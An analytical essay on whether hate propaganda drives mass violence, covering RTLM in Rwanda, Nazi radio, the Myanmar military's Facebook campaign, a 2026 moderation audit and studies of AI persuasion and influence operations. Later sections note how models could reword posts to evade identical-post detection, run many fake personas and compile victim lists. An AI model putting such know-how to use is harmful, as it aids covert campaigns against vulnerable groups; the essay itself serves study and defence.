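A modest effect could easily be real and still fail this test. Differences between communes account for 72% of the variation in coverage, and by a rough calculation, the typical remaining difference in coverage between villages in the same commune would change prosecutions by only about 6%. Other differences between villages would hide an effect that small. But the result still matters for forecasting violence, because it means a real cause can be almost useless as a predictor.

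Danning was working for the Foundation for Individual Rights in Education, an American free-speech group, and could be expected to doubt that hate radio causes violence. But Danning concedes that RTLM probably contributed to particular killings by broadcasting where victims could be found, and that an overall effect of 10% is not entirely inconsistent with earlier research.

 

Two other problems are more serious than Danning's. First, the state broadcaster, Radio Rwanda, is a poor comparison for RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott found that receiving Radio Rwanda had no significant effect on violence, and concluded that RTLM's content had mattered, rather than radio reception itself. But Yanagizawa-Drott describes Radio Rwanda as not only much less extreme than RTLM but also largely inactive in the opening weeks of the genocide, when much of the killing took place. *Studying “Radio Machete”*, the review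 by Richards and colleagues, describes the two stations as similarly extreme by the time the genocide began, which would mean Radio Rwanda was broadcasting much the same propaganda. The estimate for Radio Rwanda is also too imprecise to rule out an effect nearly as large as RTLM's. Second, the two stations shared frequencies and equipment, but the coverage map includes only RTLM's own two transmitters, so some villages mapped as having no RTLM reception may have received it.

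In *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton used what they describe as more accurate measures of RTLM coverage and participation. They found no significant link between coverage and how many people took part in an area, but violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with coverage. They suggest that the broadcasts helped form a critical mass of people who began the killing locally. On this evidence, the claim that RTLM made the killing start sooner is better supported than the claim that it added 10% to the number of killers.

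### What perpetrators said about the radio

Scott Straus reached a sceptical conclusion by other means. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, a condensed version of a 2007 article, he looked at who could hear RTLM, when the violence started and what reasons killers gave.

Straus argued that the genocide was nationwide while RTLM's signal probably was not. This shows that people could kill without hearing the station directly, but not what effect the station had where people heard it. The signal's range is also uncertain. A technician testified at the Rwanda tribunal that the Kigali transmitter was the stronger of the two, but specifications that Yanagizawa-Drott later obtained from a government agency list the Mount Muhe transmitter as ten times as powerful.

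Straus compared four guesses at the broadcast range with the dates when killing began in about two-thirds of Rwanda's communes, and none clearly matched. Nyseth Nzitatira and colleagues found a match using better coverage data, so this part of Straus's case now looks weak. A stronger argument about timing is that most of the killing happened in April, whereas the most extreme broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. However, only four of the 34 transcripts Straus analysed date from the worst month, 6 April to 7 May, and 11 are undated.

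In 2002, Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators, chosen at random in 15 prisons from those who had confessed. About 85% of those who answered said the radio had not led them to take part, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most described a core of local leaders and violent young men who recruited others face to face, going from house to house or to bars and markets.

Prisoners may lie, and people are poor judges of what has influenced them. But blaming the radio would have been a convenient excuse, and most of these men didn't use it. The 15% who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence. Straus points out that the broadcasts may have made these men more violent, or that the most hostile men may have been the ones who chose to listen.

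Straus and Yanagizawa-Drott disagree less than they seem to. If radio moved a few organizers, who then recruited their neighbours in person, the station would have increased the violence even though most killers could truthfully say that radio had not persuaded them. Yanagizawa-Drott cites Straus's interviews to explain the spillovers. Straus also argues that the broadcasts worked only because there was a war, a murdered president and a state able to mobilize villagers. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, a comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, points out that an average effect across villages cannot disprove that claim.

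### Radio in Nazi Germany and Facebook in Myanmar

Germany offers a useful comparison because control of its radio changed hands while the transmitters stayed where they were. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) combines predicted signal strength with local subscription figures, which provides some of the evidence on actual listening that Danning wanted for Rwanda. From 1929 the democratic government slanted radio news in its own favor and kept the Nazis off the air. In January 1933 Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations.

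Radio lowered the Nazi vote before the Nazis controlled its content and raised it afterwards. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio, the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%, and 41.0% in March 1933 instead of the 43.9% they won after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasting. This is better evidence that content matters than the Radio Rwanda comparison, because the same medium reached the same places in both elections.

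Adena and colleagues found that once the dictatorship was in place, Nazi radio increased both denunciations of Jews, which they measured by early deportations, and anti-Semitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The effect was strongest where anti-Semitism had a long history, for example in towns that had attacked their Jews during the Black Death of 1348–1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community and little history of anti-Semitism, the propaganda reduced both measures. Adena and colleagues infer that at least part of the effect was persuasion, because broadcasts that only showed people they could get away with denouncing Jews would not have made anyone less willing to do it.

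These outcomes fall far short of killing. *When Facebook Is the Internet* (Tähtinen, 2024) used mobile coverage in Myanmar as a proxy for access to Facebook and found no overall link with ethnic conflict, despite the hate campaign on the platform. It did find suggestive evidence that access was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict around the Rohingya crisis. The paper's 2021 version found that access reduced conflict on average, so the estimate seems sensitive to the method of analysis. Mobile coverage also can't explain the actions of soldiers who were following orders, regardless of what was on Facebook.

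### Do killers think their victims are less than human?

Many psychologists have argued that dehumanization removes moral restraint, because people feel less strongly that hurting someone is wrong when they stop seeing that person as fully human. In a 1975 experiment by Albert Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson, students punished other groups' bad decisions with what they believed were electric shocks. Students who had overheard somebody describe a group as animalistic gave stronger shocks than those who had heard a neutral or humanizing description. A few words changed the students' behaviour, but in a laboratory where the experimenter had asked them to give shocks.

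The opposing view is that people who commit violence often believe it is morally right. They want to punish, and punishment makes sense only if the victim can be guilty, can suffer and can understand why. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham tested this in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (2017). They found that dehumanizing descriptions made people more willing to harm a stranger for money, but not to harm a stranger who had behaved immorally. In their surveys, people who saw victims as having less of a mind were more likely to support drone strikes that killed civilians as a side effect, but not strikes that killed terrorists.

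Participants in these experiments only imagined doing harm, and real killers have mixed motives. Straus's interviewees mentioned intimidation, obedience, wartime fear, revenge and a wish to loot. One of the men Hatzfeld interviewed recalled the killings as more productive than farming. If Rai and colleagues are right, calling Tutsi cockroaches might have made killing easier for a man who wanted his neighbour's cattle, but had little effect on one who thought he was avenging the president.

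Historical evidence adds to the doubts. Johannes Lang, in *Questioning Dehumanization* (2010), argued that cruelty in the Nazi camps was often a way of exercising power over people whose fear and submission the guards recognized as human. Kate Manne similarly argues that people can resent and hate others for human qualities, such as ambition or defiance. In *Seven Challenges for the Dehumanization Hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over pointed out that propagandists also call their victims traitors and criminals, which only humans can be. People compare friends and children to animals too, so the comparison alone doesn't show that the speaker has stopped seeing the person as human.

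David Livingstone Smith answers that perpetrators can see victims as human and subhuman at once. This would be consistent with most of these examples, but it is hard to test because almost any behaviour towards a victim would fit it. A more modest defence is that dehumanization makes onlookers indifferent, while moral anger in the same campaign makes some people want to act. Benesch's definition of dangerous speech is compatible with this defence because it includes people who merely condone violence.

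In *Dehumanization and the Normalization of Violence* (2019), the sociologist Aliza Luft argues that many Rwandans first killed for reasons other than dehumanization, such as pressure from neighbours or fear for themselves, and came to see their victims as less than human as they kept killing. Some people killed certain Tutsi and sheltered others, which would be strange if a belief about all Tutsi had motivated them. Her argument is about the killers' attitudes, so broadcasters could still have dehumanized Tutsi from the start. The broadcasts may have given people a justification that they adopted only once they needed one.

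### What the Media Case decided

The Rwanda tribunal also had to consider causation, but only for some of the charges. In December 2003, in the Media Case, its trial judges convicted Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, co-founders of RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze, the editor of *Kangura*. The charges included genocide, conspiracy to commit genocide, and direct and public incitement. The judges found that militias had "acted on the information that was broadcast by RTLM". By Straus's count, the judgment lists about ten instances in which the station named people or places that were then attacked.

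In November 2007 the appeal judges overturned much of this, including all three conspiracy convictions. They upheld Nahimana's incitement conviction for failing to prevent or punish RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April 1994, and Ngeze's for articles *Kangura* published that year. They cleared Barayagwiza of incitement but upheld other convictions, including one for instigating killings by members of his political party. They reduced the sentences to between 30 and 35 years.

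The appeal depended partly on the difference between instigation and incitement. To convict someone of *instigating* genocide, a court must find that the words contributed substantially to killings that took place. The appeal judges accepted this link for RTLM's broadcasts after 6 April but not for earlier ones, reasoning that a longer gap between a broadcast and a death makes it more likely that something else was the real cause. *Incitement to genocide* requires no proof of such a link, because the law is meant to let states act before anyone dies.

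A conviction for incitement is therefore not evidence that the speech led to violence. The Media Case findings that bear on whether hate radio causes genocide are those on instigation, which concern particular broadcasts and killings. The appeal judges were more cautious on instigation than the trial judges.

### What follows for language models

If dehumanization weakens restraint, a language model that writes dehumanizing rhetoric could do harm well before anyone orders an attack, by making a population more willing to tolerate violence. It would then matter a lot that models refuse to compare a minority to vermin and that classifiers detect such comparisons early. The experiments by Rai and colleagues suggest that this reasoning applies best to people who stand to gain from the violence or are asked to tolerate it.

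If anger and fear matter more than dehumanization, a dangerous request to a language model may contain no slur. A model could write a sober news report that blames a minority for a murder that never happened. Because the report would describe the culprits as human, a classifier trained to find animal metaphors would miss it. Developers would need to test whether models refuse to invent atrocities or write false warnings of attack, and analysts would need to monitor for accusations as well as insults.

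RTLM may also have worked by giving instructions and showing who was in charge. A language model cannot give an anonymous account that authority, however fluent the posts, but it could help a government or militia that already has it. Monitors would look for names, addresses and official promises that nobody will be punished, which may appear only hours before an attack. Where killing begins before dehumanizing rhetoric rises, as in Luft's account, a model's refusal to write such rhetoric would do little to prevent the first killings. A classifier could still detect the later rise, which might be the first outside evidence of killing in a place that reporters cannot reach.

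In Germany, the same radio broadcasts increased denunciations in some towns and reduced them in others, so the number of posts a model can produce is a poor guide to the harm they do. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right about spillovers, most of RTLM's effect on the militias occurred through people who may never have heard the station, and a platform that counted only views would miss such people.

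## How did the campaign on Facebook in Myanmar work, and what does the platform catch now?

Investigators of the campaign against the Rohingya have better records than scholars of RTLM, who have to work from incomplete tapes. Facebook preserved the pages it removed in Myanmar, and its parent company, Meta, has confirmed that it disclosed data to UN investigators (Meta, 2023). The investigators could therefore work out who ran the pages and how. It is much less clear how the posts affected their readers.

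### How the military ran its pages

The most detailed analysis is *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, which the UN Human Rights Council created in 2018 to collect evidence for courts. The analysis covers posts by 43 Facebook pages between July and December 2017, a period that includes the 55 days before the armed attacks of 25 August. Six of the pages had links to people or organizations that Facebook banned over human rights abuses, and five of them were openly military. The other 37 showed no connection to the army, and some covered celebrity news and popular culture.

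*Reports on Myanmar Military’s Anti-Rohingya hate Speech Campaign* (Koumjian, 2024), a statement by the mechanism's head, lists technical traces left by the people behind the pages. The pages often had the same creators, administrators and editors. Staff regularly posted from IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection) that the military also used. Identical material often appeared on several pages, sometimes within minutes.

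These traces show that the pages belonged together, but not how they won an audience. The best source on that is The New York Times' *A Genocide Incited on Facebook, With Posts From Myanmar’s Military*, an October 2018 investigation that relied on five people who asked for anonymity. They said that as many as 700 people worked on the operation. The staff first set up pages that looked like news outlets or fan pages for pop stars, models and a beauty queen, and built large followings for them. They also took over the page of Ohn Maung, a widely admired army sniper whose posts about a soldier's daily life were popular. Once the pages had an audience, the staff used them to spread false news, lurid photographs and attacks on Muslims, posting when most people were online. Other staff ran troll accounts that shouted down critics and stirred up arguments in the comments.

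The mechanism counted 10,485 items of hate speech on the six pages with known links and 30 of the 37 covert ones, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). That is about 57 items a day in total, or between one and two per page. The full campaign was certainly larger. Facebook (2018) removed 46 covert pages in August 2018, another 13 in October and 425 in December, and tied all of them to the military, although some may not have existed in 2017. The police had their own network, which Facebook took down in April 2020. DFRLab's *Inauthentic anti-Rohingya Facebook assets in Myanmar removed* (2020) describes posts there that called the Rohingya terrorists and denied the atrocities against them.

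Even so, 57 items a day is not much writing for hundreds of people. Much of the work probably went into gaining followers and managing the comments.

### What the posts claimed

Most of the hate speech the mechanism describes portrayed the Rohingya as dangerous. Posts accused them of terrorism, of planning to "Islamise" the country, and of having so many children that they threatened the racial purity of the Burmese. Staff also posted photographs of corpses and falsely described them as victims of Rohingya massacres, according to one of the New York Times' sources.

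Another theme was that the Rohingya did not belong in Myanmar. The military says they come from Bangladesh, as the fact-checkers at Annie Lab (2020) note. On 1 September 2017, a week into the killings, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, wrote on his Facebook page that "our country has no Rohingya race".

People also used animal names, often in the comments. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) describes a post that called a human rights defender a Muslim and a national traitor but did not compare him to an animal. People shared it more than 1,000 times, and commenters called Muslims dogs and asked for the man to be killed.

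One of the most dangerous messages contained no abuse. In 2017, according to two of the New York Times' sources, military intelligence used Facebook Messenger to warn Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, and separately warned Muslims about protests by nationalist monks. These warnings fit Benesch's account of dangerous speech much better than any definition of dehumanization. A reviewer who saw only one of them might have thought it was a sincere attempt to protect people.

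### Reach, effect and the ranking algorithm

The evidence that the campaign reached people is fairly good. Almost 12 million people followed the pages and accounts that Facebook removed in August 2018, in a country that had about 18 million internet users, according to the New York Times. But the 12 million includes followers of Min Aung Hlaing and of the army's television network, so it doesn't measure the audience of the covert pages alone. People also don't necessarily read the pages they follow. Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, examined a later military network from 2020 and found that the same photo montage drew more than 3,000 reactions on an old, established page, 126 on a new page and 19 on a fake account. Copying a post to another page therefore added little unless that page already had an audience.

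Reactions are better evidence than follower counts, though still weak. Koumjian mentions one post with over 200 comments demanding that Rohingya be shot, killed or permanently expelled. The army ran troll accounts, so some of those commenters may have been its own staff.

None of this measures the campaign's effect on the violence. A comparison like Yanagizawa-Drott's for RTLM would need Facebook's records of who saw which posts and data on where local civilians joined the attacks. Without those records, researchers have had to use substitutes such as mobile coverage, which left Tähtinen with uncertain results.

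Amnesty makes the stronger claim that Facebook's own software made the campaign worse. It argues that Meta, which earns money from advertising, wants people to stay on the platform, so its algorithms rank posts and recommend pages by how much they engage people. In its account, inflammatory posts get many reactions, so the algorithms show them to more people, who react in turn. Amnesty concludes that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses and owes the Rohingya compensation.

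Internal documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen support the general mechanism. Company researchers wrote in 2016 that "our recommendation systems grow the problem" of extremism. In August 2019 an employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that features such as recommendations helped hate speech flourish. But these passages concern Facebook as a whole, and the second was written two years after the killings.

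The closest Amnesty comes to evidence from Myanmar itself is an activist's account of a local peace campaign. Facebook supported the campaign by releasing stickers that people could post under hateful content to object to it. According to the activist, who promoted the stickers, the algorithm counted each one as a sign of enjoyment and showed the post to more people. If that is right, objecting to hateful posts helped spread them, but this is one person's account of software that outsiders couldn't inspect. Global Witness, a campaign group, found after the 2021 coup that Facebook was recommending pages with violent pro-military content. This makes it more plausible that Facebook made similar recommendations in 2017, but doesn't prove it.

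Meta told Amnesty that it had invested significantly in Myanmar in response to the events of 2017. It declined to discuss earlier years because Rohingya refugees were suing it. In 2018 it had admitted that "we weren't doing enough" to stop people using the platform to incite violence. That was an admission of poor moderation, not of amplification. Amnesty's case that Facebook amplified these posts is plausible, and Facebook's own staff believed the general version of it, but nobody can tell from the public evidence whether ranking doubled the posts' audience or barely changed it.

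### How the court used the evidence

The International Court of Justice could find genocide without deciding whether readers acted on the posts, because it treated anti-Rohingya hate speech as one sign of what Myanmar's leaders intended. The mechanism had shared its analysis with authorities working on the case, and the court assessed separately how much weight the mechanism's reports deserved. The judges also found that Myanmar had failed in its duty to prevent genocide, because it did nothing to hold back the civilians who joined its forces, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. That finding concerns inaction during the attacks and does not establish why the civilians joined.

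Human Rights Watch's *International Court of Justice Judgment in Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) notes that neither side can appeal the judgment. Myanmar must investigate suspects and prosecute them where warranted. It must also change its laws, let displaced Rohingya return safely, and return or replace their property, or pay compensation where that isn't enough. It has two years to report to the court on these measures. Only states can be parties before the court, so the ruling imposes no obligations on Meta.

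### Why Facebook missed the campaign

Facebook had very few people who could read the posts. Amnesty reports that company staff admitted in mid-2014 that one Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, was covering Myanmar. Meta has never disclosed how many it had in 2017, though it said it hired dozens more in mid-2018.

Software could not make up for the missing reviewers. Burmese is a low-resource language, and in August 2018, a year after the killings began, Facebook still listed "better technology to identify hate speech" among the improvements it was making. In a 2022 statement carried by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, the company said it had also invested in Burmese-language technology. Neither statement included a figure for how much hate speech the software found or missed.

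That left reports from users, which did not work well either. UN investigators repeatedly reported the post about the human rights defender and called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Many Rohingya also tried the report button, and activists had warned the company in person for years.

Better classifiers might still have missed much of the campaign, because a false report of a coming attack looks like news, and one or two hateful posts a day are easy to overlook among the gossip on a fan page. The pages' behaviour was more suspicious than their words. Even someone who knew no Burmese could notice that a beauty page and a news page had the same administrator, used a military internet connection and published the same item within minutes of each other. Facebook had this information throughout. When it finally removed the covert pages, it cited "coordinated inauthentic behaviour",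 meaning that the pages misled people about who ran them, and stressed that their content was not the reason.

Outsiders cannot run this check, because they don't see IP addresses or lists of administrators. They can notice identical posts, as Annie Lab did with six supposed news pages. The check also only works against people who hide who they are, so it would not have caught Min Aung Hlaing's own page.

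### What Facebook catches in 2026

For *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026), the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar tested whether moderation has improved. From August 2025 to July 2026, it searched Facebook, Telegram and TikTok for "actionable" hate speech, meaning posts serious enough that international law would allow or require a state to restrict them. It judged posts by the six Rabat factors and gave extra weight to Myanmar's recent history. It found 612 actionable posts and followed up the 232 on Facebook.

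In the test, the group first left each post alone for a month to see whether Facebook would remove it. The group then reported every post that was still up as hate speech, using ordinary accounts inside Myanmar with no visible link to the group, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report.

After a month, 132 of the 232 posts (57%) were gone and 100 were still up. Facebook accepted 3 of the 100 reports, rejected 89 and never answered the other 8. About 15% of the appeals succeeded, which removed another 13 posts and left 84, or 36% of the original sample. (The group's own chart gives 140 deletions after the reporting stage, but 97 posts remained at that point, so the correct number is 135.)

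A post could belong to more than one category, and almost two-thirds of them did:

| Type of hate speech | Share of the 232 posts | Gone within a month | Still up at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery and slurs | 75% | 59% | 32% |
| Collective guilt (a whole group as criminals or terrorists) | 61% | 59% | 39% |
| Fabricated events, quotes or images | 22% | 47% | 42% |
| Dehumanization | 14% | 59% | 25% |
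| Sexual or gender-based degradation | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Incitement to imminent physical harm | 1% | 0% | 100% |

More than half of the posts targeted the Rohingya. As in 2017, accusations were far more common than comparisons to animals or disease, so a classifier that flagged only dehumanization would have missed about six in seven posts. Fabrications also stayed up more often than dehumanizing posts. This would make sense if software detects insults more easily than lies, but the difference is based on a few dozen posts and could be due to chance.

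Readers can infer almost nothing from the incitement row about how Facebook treats calls for violence, because it covers only two or three posts. The group left especially dangerous posts, all of which were incitement, out of the sample. It reported them at once because waiting a month to see what happened would have been indefensible.

Other features of the design affect the 57%. Facebook shows the same notice whether its software removed a post, a moderator removed it after another user complained, or the person who posted it deleted it, so users probably deleted some of the 132 posts themselves. But the group could not find posts that Facebook removed within minutes, which makes the platform look worse than it is. The group collected a purposive sample through keyword searches, Facebook's recommendations and tips from other organizations, so the sample cannot show how much hate speech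 there is in Myanmar or what share of it Facebook removes. The group does not reproduce the posts, for fear of spreading them, so nobody else can check its judgments.

The 3% may also understate how well reporting works on a post's first day. The group reported only posts that had already stayed up for a month, and these were presumably the ones that were hardest for Facebook's systems to detect or that the systems had already assessed and left up.

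Facebook rejected most reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after Human Rights Myanmar sent them, and most appeals after exactly 156 hours. Successful reports and appeals showed no such pattern. The group suspects that Facebook automatically rejects reports that nobody has looked at by a deadline, though it accepts that batch processing or another routine could produce the same result. If the suspicion is right, Facebook rejected many of these reports before any person or software had assessed the post.

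The group also spent months trying to measure whether Facebook's algorithms spread hatred, but gave up because the platforms release too little data. It noticed that brand-new accounts that searched for terms related to minorities soon received recommendations for discriminatory material. It did not identify a coordinated campaign like the one in 2017.

### Meta's changes of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes". Until then, the company had argued that automatically searching for harmful posts improved moderation, including in Myanmar. It then focused its automated systems on illegal content and the most serious violations, accepting that they would catch less of the rest.

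Human Rights Myanmar compared Meta's worldwide figures from before and after the change:

| | Second half of 2024 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions for violence and incitement | 11.5 million | 1.4 million |
| Share that Facebook found before a user reported it | 98% | 71–81% |
| Deletions for hateful conduct | 12.2 million | 2.5 million |
| Share that Facebook found before a user reported it | 95% | 66–74% |

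Multiplying these out shows that practically all of the decline was in deletions of content Facebook found itself. Deletions that began with a user's report held steady or rose slightly in both categories, at between 200,000 and 900,000 per half-year. Some of the deletions that no longer happened would have been mistakes, which the policy was meant to reduce, but the totals don't show how many.

The audit cannot show that the new policy left more hate speech online in Myanmar. It began seven months after the announcement, and Human Rights Myanmar has no earlier audit of the same kind to compare it with. Meta's figures are global, so an opposite trend in a country of Myanmar's size could go unnoticed. The group acknowledges that it cannot establish the cause. Meta could settle the question by publishing its deletion figures for Myanmar for the months before and after January 2025.

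The audit does give a reason to worry about the direction of the change. When Facebook does less of its own searching, it relies more on user reports, and in Myanmar 97 of the 100 reports the group sent led to no removals.

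## Could language models speed up such a campaign?

The Myanmar military used as many as 700 people to run its Facebook pages, and a language model could now do part of their work in seconds. That would speed up a campaign only if that part of the work, rather than some other step, was holding it back.

### Which tasks were short of people or skill

Such a campaign involves roughly six tasks. Nobody recorded which of these the organizers of the two campaigns found difficult, so the judgments on each task in the table are based on the campaigns' history.

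| Task | Rwanda, 1993–94 | Myanmar, 2017 | Would a model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composing messages | Not scarce | Not scarce | Little, except for a group without writers |
| Translating and adapting | Not scarce | Not scarce | A lot, for outsiders |
| Running many false voices | Not needed | Probably scarce | A lot |
| Making images and audio | Not scarce | Some skill needed | Somewhat |
| Distributing | Scarce without state help | Scarce, took time to build | Little |
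| Organizing violence | Local leaders did it in person | The army did it | Little with recruiting, more with finding victims |

The broadcasters in Rwanda and the soldiers in Myanmar were native speakers addressing their own people, so they had no trouble with the language. Facebook had too few moderators who spoke Burmese, and in 2017 a good translation tool might have helped its moderators more than the army.

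Running fake personas took far more labour than writing posts, and probably occupied much of the military's staff in Myanmar. Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake American personas around the 2016 election, had a team of 400 and published almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is two or three items per person per week, so writing probably took only a small part of the working day. A model that could hold conversations under hundreds of names would save much more labour than one that only wrote posts.

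A language model would also make a coordinated campaign harder to detect, because it can reword the message for each post while repeating the same claim. Propagandists often have many accounts post the same message word for word, because people are more inclined to believe a claim they have seen before, as *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains. Identical posts are easy to spot, and they helped outsiders identify linked pages in Myanmar.

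For images, the military's staff relied on old photographs of corpses with false captions. Fact-checkers can sometimes expose such a picture by finding where it first appeared, but a generated picture has no earlier source to find. Synthetic audio could also imitate the voice of a monk or mayor whom people trust. This would add an influential speaker, which Benesch's framework treats as a separate factor from the message.

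A language model is a poor substitute for the men who went from house to house in Rwanda recruiting their neighbours, but it could be much more useful for finding victims. Rwandan villagers usually knew who lived next door. A militia in a large city would need lists, and compiling them from phone records, photographs and social media takes many clerks. Governments already use models for related work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to build surveillance systems with its model Claude to identify and monitor dissidents. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Mali's government ran its surveillance platform locally with other models.

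### How well models persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on persuasion by models. The researchers had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models, which argued for one side of one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

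Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, compared with 10.6 for models told to supply facts and evidence. A 200-word text from the same kind of model moved readers by about 7 points, and a conversation added only about 3 more. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

In the study, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so a propagandist would gain little from knowing each reader's age and politics. Extra training for persuasion helped more. The team built a second model that chose, from at least 12 draft replies, the one most likely to change the listener's mind. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger commercial model from August 2024. People can run models of that size on a laptop, outside the developer's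 control. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, but this would not deter a propagandist who was inventing atrocities.

Models can now also persuade people better than expert humans can in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose their own topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models' replies averaged 294 words and came almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it.

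So the models' advantage came from delivering a lot of information quickly, which isn't possible in a one-line comment under a Facebook post. But a model that only ties with a champion debater is still a concern, because a campaign could run thousands of copies at once and could never have hired that many champions.

All of these people had agreed to sit down and talk politics with a chatbot for money. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one, had Americans use it for four weeks to get accustomed to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

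- One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.
- A control group used the ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved participants' attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers usually vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would have shifted support by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

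Velez and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. Lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, though. If the entire effect came from the 60% who did see a mention, it was about 0.06 standard deviations per person, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks seem to be weak even when they reach people. The comparison favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect within minutes. But if about 40% of that effect lasted, as in the British experiments, it would still be about four times the average effect across the stealth group.

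### From a policy opinion to a willingness to harm

None of this shows that a model could make someone more willing to hurt a neighbour. People who join a militia, or look away while others do, act under fear, pressure from neighbours and sometimes a hope of loot. No British survey reproduces those conditions, and a person gives up very little by changing their mind about basic income.

Persuading people to take even mild political action is different from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. After about seven minutes of conversation, people were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 points more likely in another. But the models and methods that changed opinions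 most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was close to zero in the first study (0.05) and statistically insignificant in both. Telling a model to supply facts worked well for changing opinions but produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies in the second study.

Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. For mass violence, the signatures are more worrying than the average shifts in opinion, because an organizer doesn't need to convert the whole population and can concentrate on getting sympathizers to act. But signing a petition is easy, legal and respectable, so we can't assume that the same seven minutes would persuade someone to join an attack.

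Chatbots can also change how people feel about groups, which is more relevant here than policy opinions. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Americans felt warmer towards the opposing party after talking to a chatbot that represented it than after talking to one about cats and dogs. The pet chatbot was, if anything, friendlier, so the improvement probably came from information that contradicted stereotypes. Information that confirms stereotypes might have the opposite effect, but an ethics board is unlikely to approve a proper test.

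Some evidence comes from propaganda that people wrote for a violent group. *Studying the Impact of ISIS Propaganda Campaigns* identified the Islamic State's recruitment messages on Twitter in 2015 and 2016 and tracked how users who saw them reacted. Messages about the material, spiritual and social benefits of joining increased online support for the group. Expressing such support is closer to violence than holding a view on immigration, but most people who express it online never take up arms.

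Average opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure, because so few people do the killing. A one-point shift in the average could reflect a large change in a few dozen young men, or no change in anyone who would take part in the killing. And propaganda can backfire, as Nazi radio did in some German towns.

### What real influence operations use models for

DC Weekly, a website run as part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 its operators copied articles almost word for word from other sites, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. Then they began using a language model to rewrite articles. They accidentally revealed this by publishing some pieces with parts of the instructions to the model still in the text.

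*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares a propaganda site before and after it began using a language model. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten older ones and ten that the model had helped to write. Both kinds persuaded readers about equally well, and readers found the site equally credible whichever kind they had read.

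The operators therefore got more output without losing quality, although Wack and colleagues can't rule out that something else at the site changed at the same time. But the older articles had taken almost no effort to write either, since the operators had stolen them. The more valuable gain was probably that the operators could now take a story from an ordinary news site and have the model make it cynical about the American government. These articles mostly served to make the site look like a newspaper, so that it could pass off a dozen or more carefully invented stories as news, such as one that Ukraine's president had bought yachts. Tens of thousands of people repeated the yacht story on social media, including members of the US Congress.

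AI companies' reports describe a similar division of labour. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. According to the same status reports, the wider effort against critics of the Chinese government still involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, even though the operators also ran AI models on their own machines.

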